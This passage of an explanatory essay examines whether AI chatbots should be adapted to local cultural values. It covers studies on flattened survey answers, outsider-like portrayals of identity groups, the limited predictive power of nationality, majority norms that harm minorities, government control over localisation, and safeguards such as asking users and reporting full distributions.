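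The single answer a model repeats isn't always the majority's. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people said "somewhat" and 26.9% "not very much", yet nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models default to a middle option close to most people's answers. But under their partial-credit scoring, always answering "somewhat" would have scored about 0.80 on this question, compared with 0.74 for "not very much". The cause may instead be the training sample, which contained only 20 people per country. The researchers had chosen them for varied answers, so distrust may have been more common among them.

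The study tested one kind of fine-tuning and no remedy, so it doesn't show that flattening is inevitable. When a model is trained to predict text, the usual penalty for wrong predictions is lowest if it gives the 60% answer a probability of 60%, so the training doesn't in itself favour 100/0. Flattening can occur when a model fits a small dataset too closely, or when the system always outputs the likeliest answer. The correction by Abels and colleagues, described earlier, restored much of the spread in simulated surveys.

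That correction suits a simulated survey better than an assistant. A chatbot that told a random 60% of users to move home and the other 40% to stay away would match the country's split of opinion exactly, but it would give many people advice that doesn't fit them.

### Speaking for a group from outside

An adapted system may also describe a group as outsiders see it, since outsiders write much of the text about any group. The words "a blind person", for example, often come from a sighted writer.

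Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested whether models answer more like members of a group or like outsiders imagining a member's answers. The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 American identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Members of each group answered for themselves, outsiders answered as they imagined a member would, and four models from 2023 answered as a member. The study compared each model's answers with both sets of human answers on six measures, which gives 24 comparisons per question.

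When the models were asked what it is like to belong to the group, their answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' than to the members' in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. On two political questions, the same was true in 27, 32 and 15 of 48 comparisons, respectively. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive. GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, linked its view of immigration to being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border.

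The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. When asked to answer as non-binary people, the models often described the same difficulty, having their pronouns ignored. Real participants gave more complex answers. One mentioned using both he/him and they/them pronouns, and another described misconceptions about pronouns and who "qualifies" as non-binary.

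Wang and colleagues consider this especially harmful for groups that others have long spoken for. Relatives and carers of autistic people, for example, have pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people themselves have often preferred accommodations and less stigma. A company that tests a product on simulated disabled users could repeat that mistake.

The four models are old and the identities are all American, so the study is only indirect evidence about current models and national cultures. But the Re3Culture study of four Asian cultures found a similar pattern, with models' answers closer to the values people attributed to their community than to people's own values.

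Some remedies helped. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants, though a gap remained. Raising the temperature made GPT-4 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's. For brainstorming, where only variety matters, personas built from details such as cats and favourite meals worked at least as well as demographic ones, so a developer can often leave identity out.

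### From the group to the person

Suppose that 60% of people in one country agree with a claim, and 40% in another. Anyone who assumes that everybody in the first country agrees and everybody in the second disagrees will be wrong about 40% of them. If the countries are equally large, each country's share differs by 0.1 from the overall share of 0.5. The variance between countries is then 0.1², or 0.01, out of a total of 0.25, so a person's country explains 4% of the variation in answers. An AI system can therefore have exact estimates for both countries and still have little information about an individual user's view.

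*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a study from Ghent University, examined how much people's country matters to how closely chatbots' answers match theirs. The researchers put questions about values and opinions to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, without assigning them a nationality, and compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 European Social Survey respondents in 30 countries. On a five-point question, the match is 1 for the same answer and falls by 0.2 with each step away. The table shows how much of the variation in respondents' average match was explained by various facts about them.

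| Known about the person | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Country | 7.3% to 27.8%, and 15% to 22% for most models |
| Country and 15 characteristics, such as education, income and religion | 27.8% to 42.8% |

The 15 characteristics without country explained about as much of the variation as country alone, or less. Even combined with country, they left more than half of the variation unexplained for every model. On the 21 questions that measure Schwartz's values, country explained much less for most models. Developers who adapt a system to "national values" in the narrow sense may therefore be dividing people by the wrong characteristic.

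These percentages measure how well people's answers match a chatbot's, which is not a direct measure of their values. If a model answers 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, people who answer 1 and people who answer 5 match it equally well, although they give opposite answers. Random error in survey answers also adds variation that nothing can explain.

Country still matters, since the gap in average match between Sweden (the highest) and Bulgaria (the lowest) was 0.09, larger than the gap between any two groups defined by a single characteristic. The gap hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the countries to have similar mixes of education, income and so on. But the match was also below average for Muslims, people with little education and people who struggle to live on their income, and adapting a system to the national average would not necessarily help them.

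Giving a model more facts about a person doesn't necessarily help it predict that person's answers. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, adding the country's name to a respondent's age and gender raised one small model's typical correlation with real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But even with a full profile of 20 facts, the typical correlation with individuals' answers within a country was at most 0.03. A simple regression on five demographic facts reached 0.21, so the profiles contained useful information that the models failed to use.

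One defence of group averages is that an assistant has to assume something when a user gives no details. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that career advice that assumes an individualist outlook is incompetent if the user is a collectivist. Dropping the local average often means using an American one. An average is defensible as a first guess if the user can see and correct it. It does the most harm when the user doesn't know the system has guessed, or when the question is as serious as whether to leave a marriage.

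### What most people think and what a system should do

Even a perfect estimate of a group's values wouldn't settle how a system should behave. If 60% of the group think a daughter should move home, concluding that a chatbot should tell her to do so requires a further premise, such as that assistants ought to follow the local majority.

Those who favour local values mostly appeal to self-government and object to values imposed from abroad. *Culture in the Code* (2026) argues that alignment with "human" values often means alignment with Western ones, and questions whether machine learning researchers should have the authority to define values for other societies. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) warns that developing nations could become "digital colonies", dependent on foreign models that don't understand their languages or laws. It proposes small models that communities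 own and govern, such as models that Indigenous communities train on their own oral histories. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) calls cultural rights a neglected category of human rights, and describes regions where the memory of colonialism and forced assimilation has made these rights a central concern.

This is a strong case for letting a community control its own system, but a weaker one for letting a foreign company fit a system to the community's average survey answers. People who told an interviewer that abortion is never justifiable were not asked what a chatbot should say to a pregnant 19-year-old.

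Opponents of cultural adaptation point to people who live under majority norms they do not share. Kazeev and Phan cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, believe that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Consensual same-sex relations are a crime in 67 countries, and surveys find that majorities in many parts of the world reject homosexuality. Large populations also accept wife-beating in some circumstances. A chatbot that followed such majorities would fail a gay teenager or a beaten wife who asked it for help, and who may have nobody else to ask. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that a system can reflect majority values while imposing serious burdens on minorities. It adds that a compromise answer may hide several groups with incompatible values.

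Some of the survey evidence that Kazeev and Phan cite concerns how people think things work, not what they approve of. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say that people commonly get jobs through personal connections, and 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. People can say this and still hate these practices. Fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon call accepting a bribe "never justifiable", which is better evidence of tolerance.

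One proposal is to hold all AI systems to a fixed minimum standard: they should be as competent as possible while remaining accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond that, they should adapt to local conventions and to real trade-offs, such as the one between individualism and collectivism. Some object that majorities have democratic legitimacy, but the proposal's supporters reply that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. Another objection is that the standard is itself Western. Supporters reply that one can check it against something other than opinion. For example, one can check accuracy against the facts, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

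This proposal's floor doesn't clearly exclude the norms they object to most. Advice that a wife should obey her husband can be lawful, sincere and free of factual errors. They say gender roles have no external benchmark, so by their own test such advice would be a legitimate local trade-off. Excluding it takes a commitment to equal rights, which someone has to defend as a value. *Positive Alignment* (2026) comes closer to doing so. It rejects a single worldwide doctrine as cultural hegemony, but proposes anchoring AI in values that at least leave room for liberty and pluralism, and acknowledges that not everyone accepts them.

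Both sides, including Kazeev and Phan, want a chatbot to respect local manners and family customs. They disagree about cases where following the majority would harm someone who never agreed to its norms. In those cases, the argument against following the majority is stronger, because the principle of self-government supports a group running its own affairs more strongly than it supports a chatbot urging a dissenter to submit.

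### Who decides what the local values are

Whoever estimates a group's values can change the result even when nobody in the group has changed their mind. A government can add or remove text, as the Chinese examples showed, and a company can choose the survey question that suits it. For example, the Americans in the study by Elster and colleagues rated power much lower for themselves than for most other people, and a developer could present either rating as American values.

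*Sovereign AI* (2025) names data, computing power, models and norms as the four pillars of national control over AI, which many governments now want. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) states that governments consistently ask for systems adapted to their own context, and describes a pilot for students in Estonia. Under OpenAI's rules, localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the reply must state what kind of information is missing and why. No customer may use the models for persecution or mass surveillance.

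A planned version for the United Arab Emirates would test such rules. According to Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42*, it would be fluent in the local dialect and might come with content restrictions. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped for a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The claim rests on this one unnamed source and doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. But OpenAI's promises about facts and omissions apply to products it offers directly to consumers, so they may not cover a version that a partner such as G42 runs.

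"Local" can also mean a government or the people who resist it. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) observes that states have used the idea of sovereignty in many conflicting ways to serve their own interests. It also notes that Indigenous nations in Canada have claimed sovereignty over their data since 1998, against the federal government.

Refusing all localisation would not remove the problem, because a handful of companies would then choose the values. Publishing the corpus, survey questions and weights behind an estimate would at least let outsiders repeat it with other data. Such publication protects people only where independent researchers are free to survey them.

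### When adapted systems write the next corpus

Adapted systems produce text, and some of it ends up in the corpora from which researchers later estimate the group's values. Suppose again that people split 60/40, and that AI systems write 24% of a later corpus, always taking the majority's side. Support in the corpus is then

0.76 × 60% + 0.24 × 100% = 69.6%

If the same systems had written for both sides in a 60 to 40 ratio, support would have stayed at 60%. AI text therefore doesn't necessarily distort the estimate, but it passes on any flattening in the systems that wrote it. The 24% is the earlier estimate of the share of web pages that contain AI text. It overstates the danger because it includes pages that AI only edited, and most of those pages probably have nothing to do with values or culturally adapted systems.

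People may also change in response to what they read. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, argues that models, people and institutions continually shape one another's values. If readers moved towards the 69.6% they saw in print, the next survey would seem to confirm the estimate. This is only an argument that such a loop is possible, and Zhang and colleagues leave the effects of deployment over time to future research.

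Researchers can partly protect themselves by keeping corpora from before 2022 and continuing to survey people. A growing gap between estimates from text and survey results would suggest that AI text is distorting the corpus. But if people's views had also moved, the gap might never appear, and it would be hard to tell AI's influence from ordinary social change.

### Safeguards

When a group is split 60/40 on a question, an assistant can describe both views instead of only the majority's. Kazeev and Phan recommend showing the range of reasonable opinion on real trade-offs, and *Positive Alignment* calls for systems that can represent several conceptions of a good life. The Community Alignment data support this indirectly, since preferences differed widely within each country. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and presenting a range of views on a factual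 question can mislead.

The most direct way to avoid inferring things about a person from their group is to ask them. Kazeev and Phan prefer a clarifying question to a guess based on the user's language or location. Asking works well when the system needs to know, for example, which country's law applies to a contract. It works less well for someone who has left their family's religion and is afraid to type that on a shared phone, so the system also needs a default that is safe for people who say nothing.

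Consulting communities can reveal what a questionnaire misses. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) warns that collecting more and more cultural data as a checklist reduces a culture to static stereotypes. The African review of mental health chatbots found that people trusted and used the chatbots more where communities had helped design them, one of the few results on actual users. But the people who speak for a community may hold the majority view themselves. Kazeev and Phan therefore also want developers to test localised replies across subgroups and to publish their fixed rules so that those affected can contest them, but they don't report a trial of either.

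Uncertainty about the estimate also matters, because a small technical choice can reverse it. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, one model was given an answer scale of bare numbers, on which 1 meant strong agreement. On whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, it ranked the 30 countries in nearly reverse order, with a correlation of −0.82. A developer who trusted that ranking would have treated the most tolerant countries as the least tolerant. Stating in words what the two ends of the scale meant removed most of the error across questions of this kind.

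The same study found that averaging the real survey results of neighbouring countries gave a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the model. It recommends checking estimates question by question and reporting the answer format. Johnson wants evaluators to report whole distributions instead of single verdicts. For the question about the ill parent, such a report might show that 75% of men and 45% of women think the daughter should move home. A developer who saw only the overall 60% would miss this difference.
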